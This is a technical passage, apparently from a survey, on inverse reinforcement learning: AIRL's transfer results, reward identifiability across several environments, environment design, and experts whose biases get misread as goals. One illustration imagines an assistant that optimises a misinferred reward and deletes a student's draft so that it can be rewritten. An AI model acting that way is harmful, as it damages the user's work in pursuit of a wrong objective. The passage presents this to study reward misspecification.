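
Other researchers reran AIRL on the same two transfer tasks. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* both proposed new methods and used AIRL as a baseline. Their state-only results were close to the original ones:

| Experiment | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | −8.82 | 130.3 |
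| *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) | −8.07 | 175.5 |
| *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) | −8.87 | 111.7 |

The 2018 paper also tested the unrestricted reward, which scored −19.3 in the maze and 46.1 on the ant. These scores are again worse than those of the state-only reward, but much better than in the original experiment. The 2022 paper's variant of AIRL, which adds a weight for each state, raised the ant's score to 298.1 but made almost no difference in the maze.

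AIRL's results are less consistent in other experiments. *oIRL* (2020) applied AIRL to ants altered in other ways. On an ant with one shortened leg, AIRL's reward led to a score of 134.3, compared with 335.4 for the true reward. On a "big ant", AIRL's reward led to −11.6, compared with 142.9 for the true reward. In the maze that Gleave and colleagues used to test EPIC, new policies trained on a state-only AIRL reward did badly even with the wall in its original position. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* left AIRL out of its results because AIRL's training was unstable.

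Arnob's off-policy version succeeded in the maze, with large differences between runs, but failed on the disabled ant. He suggests that the exact leg lengths in the original experiment may have favoured AIRL. The task was learnable, though, since the same robot scored 1,089 with the true reward. His agents also explored little at first because they started from the policy learned in the original environment. Starting episodes from random points along an expert's path improved the maze results, but this requires an expert.

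### Is the training algorithm to blame?

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that AIRL's rewards should almost always transfer in large environments, and that failures to transfer come from the reinforcement learning algorithms used with it. They consider the decomposability condition too strict and too hard to check, and replace it with a condition on the matrix P, whose entries are the expert's probabilities of moving from one state to another.

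Their derivation averages the shaping equation over the expert's actions, which gives

(γP − I)f = b,

where I is the identity matrix and b is the difference between the learned and true rewards. They conclude that f is constant if, as γ approaches 1, the rank of P − I is one less than the number of states. (The rank is the number of independent rows.) Since P is usually unknown, they treat it as random, with every set of transition probabilities equally likely. They prove that P − I then has the required rank with high probability when there are many states. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states agree.

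However, the conclusion doesn't follow, because averaging over actions discards the requirement that the shaping term be the same for every action. The original proof used that requirement to show that f is constant. The game with two useless buttons is a counterexample. Its P − I has rows (−0.25, 0.25) and (0.75, −0.75) and so has rank 1, as required for two states, yet a reward with the wrong sign still explains the expert's behaviour. The random matrices are also unlike most environments, because they let the agent jump from any state to any other, whereas a robot can move only to nearby positions. Zhang and colleagues extend the result to environments with a few obstacles, but when they simulated wider barriers, the matrices moved further from the pattern their theory predicts.

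Their experiments compared PPO, which learns only from the current policy's actions, with SAC, which reuses stored ones, both for learning the reward and for training the new agent. They tested transfer on three changes of maze and two changes to the ant, one with disabled legs and one with legs twice as long. The best combination used PPO to learn the reward and SAC to train the new agent, and it came close to SAC with the true reward in all five tests. Using PPO for both stages did well only in the simplest maze. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly whichever algorithm trained the new agent, which fits Arnob's failure on the ant.

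Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the extra variance from correcting for the age of stored actions, although standard SAC doesn't make the correction they analyse. A simpler explanation is that AIRL's discriminator is poorly suited to stored actions, as Orsini and colleagues found in imitation learning. Either way, a poor score after transfer can come from the second training run rather than the reward, so early results with weaker algorithms may underestimate AIRL.

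### Hiding the dynamics from the discriminator

DARL, which averages discriminators saved during training, handles changed dynamics differently. It lets the reward depend on the action but tries to remove the information a discriminator would need to learn a shaped reward. To give an action a bonus based on the state it leads to, a discriminator must be able to predict that state, at least implicitly.

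Luo and colleagues therefore use one network to compress the state into a code and another to compress the action, and the discriminator receives only the two codes. The networks are separate because a joint one could predict the next state internally and include the prediction in its code. A further network, q, tries to predict the next state s′ from the codes z. The encoders learn to reduce

average log q(s′ | z) for the real next states − average log q(s′ | z) for shuffled next states.

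If q is accurate enough, this difference is an upper bound on the *mutual information* between the codes and the next state, which is how much one reveals about the other. When the difference is zero, q assigns the real next state no more probability than a state taken from another moment.

The results depend strongly on how heavily the designer weights this objective. If the weight is too low, the codes still contain the dynamics, and if it is too high, they lose information about the task. This loss is hard to avoid because a robot's current position and speed largely determine its next ones, so a discriminator with no information about the next state would also have very little about the current one.

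Each test episode used one of 20 gravity settings, from about half to nearly twice normal. Policies trained on DARL's reward learned faster than those trained on the true reward and performed at least as well as a GAIL policy transferred unchanged. The tests offer limited support for state-only AIRL. Its reward evaluated policy updates correctly more often than the unrestricted version's did on three of the four robots, but on HalfCheetah the unrestricted reward was correct 51% of the time and the state-only reward much less often. DARL did far better than both, but no theorem guarantees that its reward will transfer.

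### How far a reward can transfer

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour ask how much the dynamics can change before a reward learned from one expert stops working. They allow the reward to depend on the action, and they don't require the demonstrations to determine the expert's policy exactly.

A reward can be represented as a point in a space with one axis for each state-action pair. Potential shaping moves this point within a flat subspace that has as many dimensions as there are states. In a two-dimensional picture, the subspace is a line, and the expert's behaviour determines which of many parallel lines the reward lies on, but not where on the line it is. New dynamics tilt the lines, so a learned reward that was on the right line in training may be far from the right line under the new dynamics.

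*Principal angles* measure this tilt when the subspaces have several dimensions. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on up to the largest angle, θ_max. The first angle is always zero because adding a constant to the reward is shaping in every environment.

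For one expert, the regret in the new environment is at most

(2/η) × the larger of 2ε/σ and D² sin² θ_max.

Here ε measures how far the expert is from optimal under the learned reward, D is the largest distance between any two rewards that the method allows, and η and σ depend on the environment and the expert's noise. Small changes in the dynamics give small angles, so even an unrestricted reward should transfer to environments that are similar enough. Skalse and Abate show that changing a single state can put two feasible rewards at the maximum distance. This doesn't contradict the claim about transfer, because their distance ignores the size of the rewards, which the bound here limits.

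In the example with A, G and D, swapping the buttons produces a largest angle of only about 18°. The shaped reward still sent the agent to the wrong state, because it contained a penalty of 9 and the bound grows with the square of D. In larger problems, the link between dynamics and angles is also weak. The sine of θ_max is at most

γ/(1 − γ) × √(number of states / number of actions) × (size of the change in the transition matrix).

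With 100 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.99, the first two factors multiply to 495, so a change larger than about 0.002 can push this limit above 1, where the formula guarantees nothing.

The second angle, θ₂, matters when two experts share a reward but act under different dynamics. If θ₂ is above zero, perfect knowledge of both policies determines the reward up to a constant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use a second version of the two-state game to show why this is not enough with real data. In this version, the next state is state 1 three quarters of the time, except that one button in state 0 makes staying there slightly more likely. Suppose the button raises the chance of staying by one percentage point, with γ = 0.9 and a temperature of 1. An expert who prefers state 1 would press it about 49.8% of the time, and one who prefers state 0 about 50.2%. Telling them apart would take roughly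 50,000 button presses recorded in state 0.

Their bound for two experts reflects this difficulty. If ε limits how far either expert is from optimal under the learned reward, the regret under *any* new dynamics is at most

ε / [ησ sin²(θ₂/2)].

Halving a small angle makes the bound about four times as large. For the usual noisy expert, the bound also contains the factor exp(2R / [τ(1 − γ)]), where R is the largest reward and τ the temperature. With R = τ and γ = 0.9, this factor is e²⁰, or about 500 million. The bounds are therefore more useful for comparing environments than for predicting regret.

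A simulation on a windy grid supports the comparison. One expert acted in a north wind and the other in an east wind. Stronger winds increased the second principal angle, and the learned reward came closer to the true one. It also worked better in two new environments, one with a south wind and one with no wind but reassigned buttons. Villin and colleagues used principal angles to construct even or uneven mixes of training dynamics for their test of learned rewards.

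### Using data from the new environment

The methods described so far finish learning the reward before the new agent starts training. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where the designer also has recordings from the new environment, but these contain no rewards or expert demonstrations. The two environments can differ in their dynamics, discount factor and temperature.

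They settle the ambiguity in advance with an anchor, as GenPQR does, and then look at how errors in the estimated reward affect the new agent. A *modular* method first fits a value function to the expert's data, converts it into a reward and then solves the Bellman equation for the new environment. The fitted function never satisfies its own equation exactly, and the leftover error goes straight into the reward. A *coupled* method solves both sets of equations together. If b₁ and b₂ are the leftover errors in the old and new environments, the coupled method in effect replaces b₂ with

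b₂ + (I − M)(I − γP)⁻¹ b₁.

P contains the old environment's transition probabilities under the anchor policy, and M averages over that policy's actions. The added term cancels the direct effect of a small fitting error in the old environment. It can't remove errors caused by too little data on either environment's dynamics.

Hao and colleagues tested both methods on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 treatment combinations, using "no treatment" as the anchor. They changed how patients responded to treatment, then gave each method 2,500 expert episodes from the original simulator and 25,000 ordinary episodes from the changed one. At the lowest temperature, coupling reduced the mean squared error of the new Q-values from 5.41 to 3.17. Regret fell only from 0.171 to 0.168, which can happen because better value estimates improve a policy only if they change which actions it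 prefers.

A second coupled method, which started from the modular solution and learned a correction, also had a regret of 0.168. Its reward was much less accurate, with a squared error of 18.6, compared with 5.6 for the modular method and 4.8 for the fully coupled one. A more accurate reward therefore did not reliably lead to a better policy. The experiment also assumed that the anchor was correct, so it measured the effect of estimation errors but not the effect of choosing the wrong reward from the feasible set.

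## Learning one reward from several environments

In the example with states A, G and D, an expert who presses right in A may want to reach G, or may simply like the right button. Demonstrations from one environment can't separate these motives. Suppose the expert is noisy, with a temperature of 1, and γ = 0.9. Let δ be the reward for pressing right in A minus the reward for pressing left there, and let g be the value of being in G minus the value of being in D. The log-odds of pressing right are then

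δ + 0.9g.

The true reward has δ = 0 and g = 10. The shaped reward that led the new agent to the wrong state has δ = 9 and g = 0. Both give log-odds of 9, so observing more presses would make the estimate of the log-odds more precise but would not distinguish the two rewards.

If someone swaps the buttons, right leads to D and the log-odds become δ − 0.9g. An expert with the true reward now has log-odds of −9. Adding the two measurements gives 2δ = 0, and subtracting the second from the first gives 1.8g = 18, so δ is 0 and g is 10, as in the true reward.

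### When two environments are enough

Rolland and colleagues work out the general case in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For a single noisy expert, Cao and colleagues' formula gives one reward for every possible value function V. With two environments, the two formulas have to give the same reward:

λ log π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s′ | s, a) V₁(s′) = λ log π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s′ | s, a) V₂(s′).

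With n states and k actions, this gives nk equations for the 2n unknown values in V₁ and V₂. At most 2n − 1 of the equations can be independent, because adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour. Rolland and colleagues prove that the two experts determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the number of independent equations, or rank, is 2n − 1. The rank depends only on the dynamics and discount factors, so a designer can check it before collecting demonstrations.

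The example with A, G and D needs five independent equations, but only four of its six are independent. The equations don't determine the reward for being in A, because no button leads there.

In 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always the required 35. It was also high enough on a 10 × 10 grid where a random move replaced the chosen one 40% of the time for one expert and 20% for the other. Two experts can share an environment if they discount the future at different, known rates. The condition on the dynamics is then the same as for identifying a state-only reward from a single expert.

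Some variables, such as the wind, change regardless of what the agent does. A reward bonus for every step with a north wind doesn't affect the agent's decisions, so no number of experts can reveal it. Not knowing the bonus is harmless as long as the agent can't control the wind, so a learner may not need to recover the full reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward consistent with two experts trains the best policy in a third environment if and only if an expert in that environment would reveal nothing more about the reward. On a grid with four wind directions, observing experts under four different wind patterns was enough to train the best policy under a new pattern, even though the reward remained undetermined.

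Restricting the form of the reward can also help identify it. In a model of corporate investment where a firm's productivity fluctuates on its own, two environments gave a rank of 552, below the required 799. When the learner assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, the same two environments determined it completely, including the constant.

A rank doesn't indicate how much data the learner needs, so Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use principal angles instead. If the designer has only estimated the dynamics, small errors can also make dependent equations look independent. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a margin by which the estimated equations must pass the rank test.

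### Many tasks for the same person

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) varies the task as well as the dynamics. Each task has its own known reward, such as points for parking a car. The agent has to learn the person's unknown, state-only reward, which applies in every task and covers things like not boxing in other cars.

If the agent can choose the tasks, it can find the shared reward by binary search. It uses an environment where the person can either stay in the current state or move to a reference state, where the reward is 0. Suppose the task adds a reward of 0.3 per step in some state. If the person stays, the shared reward there is at least −0.3, and if they leave, it is at most −0.3. The agent then chooses the next task's reward to halve the remaining range. One demonstration halves the range for every state at once, so the number of demonstrations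 doesn't depend on the number of states. If the shared rewards lie between −1 and 1, ten demonstrations determine each one to within 0.001.

This efficiency requires a person who never makes mistakes, shows what they would do in every state, and agrees to perform artificial tasks. In the paper's other setting, the agent has no control over the tasks. It proposes a policy for each one, and the person gives a demonstration only if the policy loses more than ε compared with the best one. (The paper multiplies returns by 1 − γ, so the loss is roughly an average per step.)

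The agent keeps a region of possible rewards in the shape of an ellipsoid and acts on the reward at its centre. Each mistake shows that the true reward lies on one side of a plane through the centre, so the agent discards the other side and fits a smaller ellipsoid around the rest. With d unknown rewards, the number of mistakes is at most

2d(d + 1) log(4√d / ε).

In a corridor with five squares, four rewards are unknown once the agent sets one to 0. With ε = 0.1, the bound is 175 mistakes, however many tasks follow. Amin and colleagues also prove that an unlucky sequence of tasks can force any algorithm to make on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes.

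An agent can make few mistakes without having learned the reward. While the same task keeps coming up, the agent can copy the first demonstration and never surprise the person. But it learns nothing more about the reward, so its next mistake comes when the task changes.

### Asking for help where the current reward might fail

Real experts can't perform a new artificial task for every step of a binary search, but a designer can often move some obstacles or change a robot's load. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the environment for each demonstration in three steps:

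1. Use the demonstrations so far to estimate how probable each possible reward is.
2. For each available environment, find the policy with the lowest expected regret over these rewards.
3. Ask the expert for a demonstration in the environment where even this policy has the highest expected regret.

In the original corridor, suppose the coin is worth 1 and the pit's value is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. For an agent that starts on square 3, walking to the coin is optimal whatever the pit is worth, so the expected regret is 0 and a demonstration from there would not help. From square 2, walking to the coin is a mistake if the pit is worth more than 0.81, and the expected regret is about 0.008. The method would therefore select square 2 as the expert's starting point. If the expert walks to the coin, the learner can rule out values above 0.81.

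One test used a maze with three goals and several strips of lava, and the learner could add or move obstacles. It saw two expert demonstrations in each of three mazes. With mazes chosen by this method, the learned reward included all three goals and most of the lava. In a single fixed maze, the expert only went to the nearest goal, so the learner couldn't find the others. Randomly generated mazes did not reveal all the goals either.

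For larger problems, Kleine Buening and colleagues adapted AIRL. All environments share one state-only reward network, and each has its own shaping network and agent. As with seed levels, each discriminator compares the expert and the agent in the same environment. The learner could collect demonstrations in 20 versions of each task, and they tested on 10 others. Every method received 50 demonstrations. They trained new policies on the frozen rewards and ran the copied policies unchanged. In the table of test results, random play scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

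| Method | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL, chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| AIRL, random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| AIRL, one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| GAIL policy, one environment | 17 | 34 | −6 | 110 |
| Cloned policy, one environment | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

On the two robots in the middle columns, most of the benefit came from having several environments rather than from choosing them carefully. Choosing them carefully gave higher averages in the maze and on Swimmer, but results varied so much between runs that these gaps are weak evidence. In the maze, giving single-environment AIRL more demonstrations made no significant difference.

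On Swimmer, both copied policies did far better than any policy trained on a learned reward. The robot evidently didn't need to swim differently when gravity and body shape changed, so a learned reward offered little benefit, and retraining on an imperfect one could make performance worse.

### Measuring what an environment can reveal

Villin and colleagues choose environments by how much the expert's behaviour there would reveal about the reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights θ, and the expert is noisy with a known temperature. Let V\*(θ) be the highest value achievable in an environment, including the bonus for randomness. The slope of V\* with respect to the weights gives the expert's feature expectations, so the *curvature* of V\*, its matrix of second derivatives, measures how quickly the expert's behaviour changes with the weights.

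A single choice between two buttons shows why this measures information. If one button is worth x and the other 0, then at a temperature of 1 the value is log(1 + eˣ). Its slope is the probability p of pressing the first button, and its curvature is p(1 − p). The curvature is 0.25 when x = 0 but only about 0.00012 when x = 9. At x = 9 the expert presses the first button almost every time, as they would at x = 8 or x = 10, so the presses barely distinguish these values. Measuring x to the same precision takes about 2,000 times as many presses at x = 9 as at x = 0.

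The curvature is exactly zero in some directions, such as potential shaping and changes to the rewards of unreachable states. Another environment may have positive curvature in one of these directions.

The learner adds up the curvature of every environment it has used. For each environment it could use next, it finds the direction in which that environment's curvature is largest relative to this total. This largest ratio is the environment's *information gain*. Villin and colleagues prove that the regret in an environment is at most its information gain times a factor that is the same for all environments. The environment where the learner has the most left to learn therefore also has the highest bound on regret, and the learner requests its next demonstration there. Because the curvature depends on the unknown reward, the learner first goes through all the environments in turn as a warm-up.

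For a new environment that wasn't available for demonstrations, the bound on regret has two parts. Leaving out logarithms, it has the form

C₁ / (number of demonstrations) + C₂ × (curvature of the new environment in directions that no training environment reveals).

The first part shrinks as data accumulate, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments are available. Choosing well among those environments also reduces it. The second part is a bias that only adding a different environment can reduce, however much data is collected from the same ones.

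### A thousand unseen environments

The test of learned rewards in the opening section comes from this paper. It had two versions. The ten training environments differed from one another by similar amounts in one version and by uneven amounts in the other. The table gives the highest regret, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 unseen dynamics after 100 demonstrations.

| Method | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
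|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Environment design | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Cloned policy, one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| RIME, a policy from several environments | 4.9 | 24.5 |
| GAIL, one environment | 26.6 | 96.1 |

Active choice made little difference in the evenly varied set, where it used all ten environments about equally often. In the uneven set, it concentrated on the environments that shared the most with the others and on the one that differed most from the rest. Taking each environment in turn produced many demonstrations that repeated information the learner already had, and did barely better than the cloned policy.

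The reward learned from one environment did worse than the cloned policy in both sets. This contradicts the simplest argument for learning a reward, that it should adapt better than a cloned policy. One explanation is that the noisy expert's feasible set also contains log π(a | s), the reward equivalent to the clone. The match is only approximate here, because these tasks have a deadline and the expert's policy changes as the deadline approaches. IRL picked a different reward from roughly the same set, and optimising the arbitrary part of that reward in new dynamics apparently did more harm than repeating the expert's actions.

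GAIL's result is much worse still. The experiment seems to use GAIL's discriminator as the reward for training new policies, just as it uses the rewards learned by the other methods, but Fu and colleagues had already argued that this discriminator is unsuitable as a reward.

### Why an impossible maze can help

Villin and colleagues also tested 100 random mazes of 49 squares each, where the expert could wait on any of three goals to collect rewards. Without the warm-up, active choice reached the same regret with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. Many of the mazes it chose most often were unsolvable, with every goal behind a wall.

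In such a maze, the noisy expert wanders at random through the squares it can reach. If one of these squares had a higher reward, the expert would linger there, so random wandering is evidence that they all have the same reward. In a solvable maze, the expert heads for a goal and reveals much less about the squares off its path.

Kleine Buening and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the later paper, had written that unsolvable mazes give no information at all, and they considered their method's tendency to avoid them an advantage. In such mazes every policy earns about the same reward, so regret is close to zero, and a method that looks for high regret tends not to request demonstrations there. But information about the empty squares can matter in another maze, where a wrong reward for an empty square might distract the agent from a goal.

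The bounds and experiments cover only small problems with a finite list of environments and rewards that are linear in known features. The learner also has to compute an optimal policy for every environment it has used. The guarantee requires a long warm-up, yet the method did better without one, so the theory doesn't fully explain the results. If the temperature is wrong, the bound includes an error that more data can't remove.

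### Teaching with more than demonstrations

A person can also compare two plays, correct part of one, or press an emergency stop. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, study how a teacher who knows the true reward should combine such feedback across environments. They assume a teacher who makes no mistakes and a reward w · φ with known features. Each piece of feedback then says that one play is at least as good as another, which gives an inequality

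w · (features of the better play − features of the worse play) ≥ 0.

One demonstration implies many inequalities, because the expert's action in each state has to be at least as good as every alternative. With five pieces of feedback on a small grid, demonstrations therefore narrowed the possible rewards the most. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed them the most, since they can also rank two bad behaviours, which demonstrations can't do.

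But even unlimited feedback from one environment may not be enough. In a corridor without a pit, for example, no two plays differ in how often they visit a pit, so the inequalities from that corridor don't constrain the pit's weight. More generally, Larian and colleagues prove that when a second environment contains plays that differ in a direction missing from the first, some wrong reward satisfies every inequality from the first environment but violates one from the second.

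HSCOT lists all the distinct inequalities that feedback in the training environments could produce. It repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most new inequalities until it has covered the whole list, and then picks individual pieces of feedback in the same way. The experiments used 6 × 6 grids and mazes with lava. Each experiment generated 50 layouts, held out 10 and was repeated ten times.

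Rewards learned from HSCOT's choices had zero regret on the held-out grids and close to zero in the held-out lava mazes, for every type of feedback. Feedback chosen at random, with the same budget, left substantially higher regret on the grids and some regret in the lava mazes, even though it covered more environments. With demonstrations in the lava mazes, for example, the random choices covered 7.1 environments on average and HSCOT's covered 5.5. The results therefore depended on which comparisons between plays the environments made possible, not on how many environments there were.

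The type of feedback also mattered more when the choice was random. With a random choice, emergency stops worked better than comparisons in the lava mazes. This is because people stop an agent just before it enters the lava, whereas two random plays rarely differ in how much lava they touch.

HSCOT needs the true reward to judge which trajectory in each pair is better, so it can't replace a method for learning that reward. Its results are closer to an upper limit on what well-chosen feedback could achieve with a perfect teacher in deterministic environments. A real teacher might still use it to prepare a short set of examples for a robot.

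### A reward for what the tasks have in common

The methods so far assume that the environments share states or known features. *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States* (Gui and Doshi, 2025) instead learns a shared description of the states from the demonstrations. In the paper's example, several four-legged ants each have a different pair of legs disabled. Their leg movements differ, but their torsos move in much the same way, so a reward that depends on the torso should suit all of them.

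TraIRL compresses each state into a short code. One encoder serves all the training tasks, and each task has its own decoder, which learns to reconstruct the original state from the code. A discriminator learns to tell the expert's codes from the agent's, and this also trains the encoder to keep information that separates good behaviour from bad. A separate network then learns a reward for each code. In a new task, the encoder and reward network stay fixed while a new policy learns from the reward they produce.

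Gui and Doshi trained on two versions of each task and tested on others. They used a simulated runner with its front or rear leg disabled, ants with different disabled legs, and a robot arm feeding a person who sat still or had tremors. The next table gives true rewards in the new tasks. RIME and I2L are imitation methods designed for changed dynamics.

| Method | Runner, no disabled leg | Ant, legs 1 and 3 disabled | Ant, legs 0 and 2 disabled | Robot scratching an itch |
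|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL, several environments | 3,726 | 2,098 | 2,190 | −17.3 |
| RIME | 4,061 | 2,191 | 2,188 | −11.6 |
| I2L | 4,513 | 2,585 | 2,618 | −10.1 |
| TraIRL | 5,835 | 2,918 | 3,157 | −3.8 |
| Expert | 6,420 | 3,369 | 3,591 | −1.2 |

TraIRL and I2L did about equally well in the training tasks, so TraIRL's advantage in the new tasks isn't just due to better imitation. The last column is weaker evidence about the learned reward. Feeding and scratching have different goals, so Gui and Doshi gave every method a hand-written bonus for reaching the goal. The learned reward only had to cover the rest, such as moving the arm precisely towards a person.

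Gui and Doshi also give a theorem on when a reward transfers. It requires the experts in the old and new tasks to produce similar distributions of codes, and the trained agent to match the expert in the old tasks. But their definition of a transferable reward compares the new task's expert with a policy trained in an *old* task, so the theorem doesn't bound the regret of a policy trained in the new one. They report that the codes brought the tasks closer together, with distances between the old and new runners of about 0.6 in codes and 2 to 3 in raw states. The two distances are on different scales, though, so this comparison is weak evidence by itself, and the scores after retraining are stronger.

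Keeping only what the tasks share could also discard information the reward needs. If the training tasks never show the expert reacting to a hazard, the encoder may not retain information about it, and the reward would be underfitted in a task where the hazard appears. Gui and Doshi acknowledge that the method fails when the experts' codes are distributed very differently in the old and new tasks.

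### When the goals differ

If different demonstrations come from people with different goals, a single reward for all of them would be wrong. In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) infer a separate reward for each demonstration. They use a prior that describes how closely the rewards are related, so evidence about one person's goal also helps estimate the others'.

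*Meta-inverse reinforcement learning* uses a similar idea to prepare for new tasks. It learns from many earlier tasks what rewards tend to look like, so that it can infer the reward for a new task quickly. For example, after seeing players collect coins, keys and gems, a learner might need only one more demonstration to tell which prize counts in the next game. Larian and colleagues contrast this with their own aim of learning a single reward that works in new environments without further adjustment. A shared reward is the better fit when only the environment changes, but a meta-learned prior is more suitable when the goal changes, provided an expert is available to demonstrate each new task.

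## When the expert is not what the method assumes

Demonstrations from several environments can determine a reward, but only if the learner knows how the expert turns rewards into actions. People have habits and false beliefs, and they often plan only a few steps ahead. A method that doesn't allow for this can interpret their errors as preferences, and an agent trained on the inferred reward will then pursue those errors as goals.

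### Three models of behaviour

A *behaviour model* is a rule that turns a reward into a policy. IRL methods run such a rule in reverse, and most of them use one of three:

- *Optimality*: the expert always takes an action with the highest Q-value.
- *Boltzmann rationality*: the expert takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). Here β is one divided by the temperature, so β = 0 means random choices and a very large β means almost perfect ones.
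- *Maximum causal entropy*: the expert maximises the reward plus a bonus for random choices.

Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy both describe a noisy expert, but the two experts plan differently. The Boltzmann expert's Q-values are calculated as if every later action will be optimal, while the entropy-maximising expert also counts a bonus for the entropy of its later choices. Skalse and Abate (2022) point out in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an entropy maximiser may often take an action that earns less reward, which it might do to reach a state with many equally good actions.

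### A habit that becomes a goal

Suppose the corridor game also has a wait button. A player starts on square 3, walks to square 4, always waits there once out of habit, and then takes the coin. The true reward is 1 for the coin and 0 for each empty square, so waiting is a small mistake that lowers the player's return from 0.81 to 0.73.

In the recording, the player presses wait and right equally often on square 4. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the two buttons have the same Q-value there, for any positive β. Suppose the other rewards are given and the learner only has to find r, the reward for standing on square 4. Pressing right is worth r + 0.9. If this is the highest value the player can get from square 4, pressing wait is worth r + 0.9(r + 0.9). The two are equal when r = 0.1, so the learner interprets the player's habit as a preference for square 4.

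If the coin is moved to square 6, the learned reward makes waiting on square 4 forever worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, while walking on to the coin is worth 0.1 + 0.9² = 0.91. A new agent therefore stays on square 4 and never collects the coin. More recordings of the same player would not help, because they would contain the same habit.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives a more familiar example. A student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work, but a learner that assumes the student gives in to short-term pleasures might infer that the student enjoys writing at night. An assistant optimising that reward could delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

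### Why simplicity does not separate goals from mistakes

A learner could try to infer the habit and the goal together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone isn't enough for this, even if the learner prefers simple explanations. They model a person as a reward and a *planner* that turns any reward into a policy. Any reward fits any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the observed policy. Any policy an agent follows on the person's behalf has at least half the largest possible regret under some compatible reward.

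Observing the person in more environments doesn't solve this problem. The results on learning from several environments assume a fixed planner, but here the planner can vary along with the reward.

One might hope to rule out such odd explanations by choosing the pair with the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann measure this by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair. But three useless pairs are among the shortest:

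| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and follows the observed policy | 0 everywhere |
| Maximises the immediate reward | 1 for each observed action, 0 for the others |
| Minimises the immediate reward | −1 for each observed action, 0 for the others |

Any compatible pair is enough to compute the policy, so no pair can be much shorter than the policy itself. Each pair in the table is only a few lines of code longer than the policy. The correct pair also has an equally simple opposite. A player who wants the coin and plans well behaves exactly like one who hates the coin and plans as badly as possible, and reversing two signs in the program turns one into the other.

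These results assume a programming language in which such operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, based on qualitative arguments, that a sensible account of a person is *more* complex than the useless ones. A sensible account would have to explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so the account would need information that isn't in the behaviour. The problem of the opposite pair doesn't depend on this conjecture.

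Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, assumptions about goals or rationality that it can't derive from observation. Some can be modest. In the corridor, assuming the player does better than random play rules out the reward of 0 everywhere and the rewards with reversed signs. Assuming the reward depends only on the state rules out a reward for each observed press. But both assumptions allow the false liking for square 4, so assumptions that exclude absurd answers can still leave a harmful one.

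Evidence about how the expert makes decisions could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one possible hand would beat hers, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have calculated that Bob probably has a weaker hand, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his confidence that he will win. Her call is consistent with both rewards, even though they are opposites. Reading the algorithm in Alice's head would distinguish them if we could tell which part estimates the cards and which part reads Bob, but the labels we give to parts of a brain, or even of a program, may be misleading.

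### Learning the bias from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether modest assumptions are enough to infer a person's reward in practice. They assumed the person plans in the same way across similar tasks. In one version, they also assumed the person is close to optimal, and in another, that the learner knows the person's reward in some tasks.

Their planner was a neural network that takes a maze and a reward as input and outputs a policy. To use the assumption of near-optimality, they first trained this network to imitate an optimal player, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations. The 12 simulated players included short-sighted players, players tempted by small nearby rewards, and overconfident players that overestimated how often their moves would succeed. Half of the 12 players also chose their actions with some randomness. The next table shows the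 true reward that an optimal planner earned by planning with the learned rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Method | Average of 12 players | Optimal player | Noisy overconfident player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural planner, assumes optimality | 67.0 | 87.3 | 7.0 |
| Neural planner, assumes Boltzmann rationality | 79.7 | 73.9 | 84.1 |
| Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 79.2 |
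| Planner and rewards learned together, optimal start | 86.4 | 88.5 | 86.3 |
| Planner and rewards learned together, no such start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact planner instead of a neural network | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

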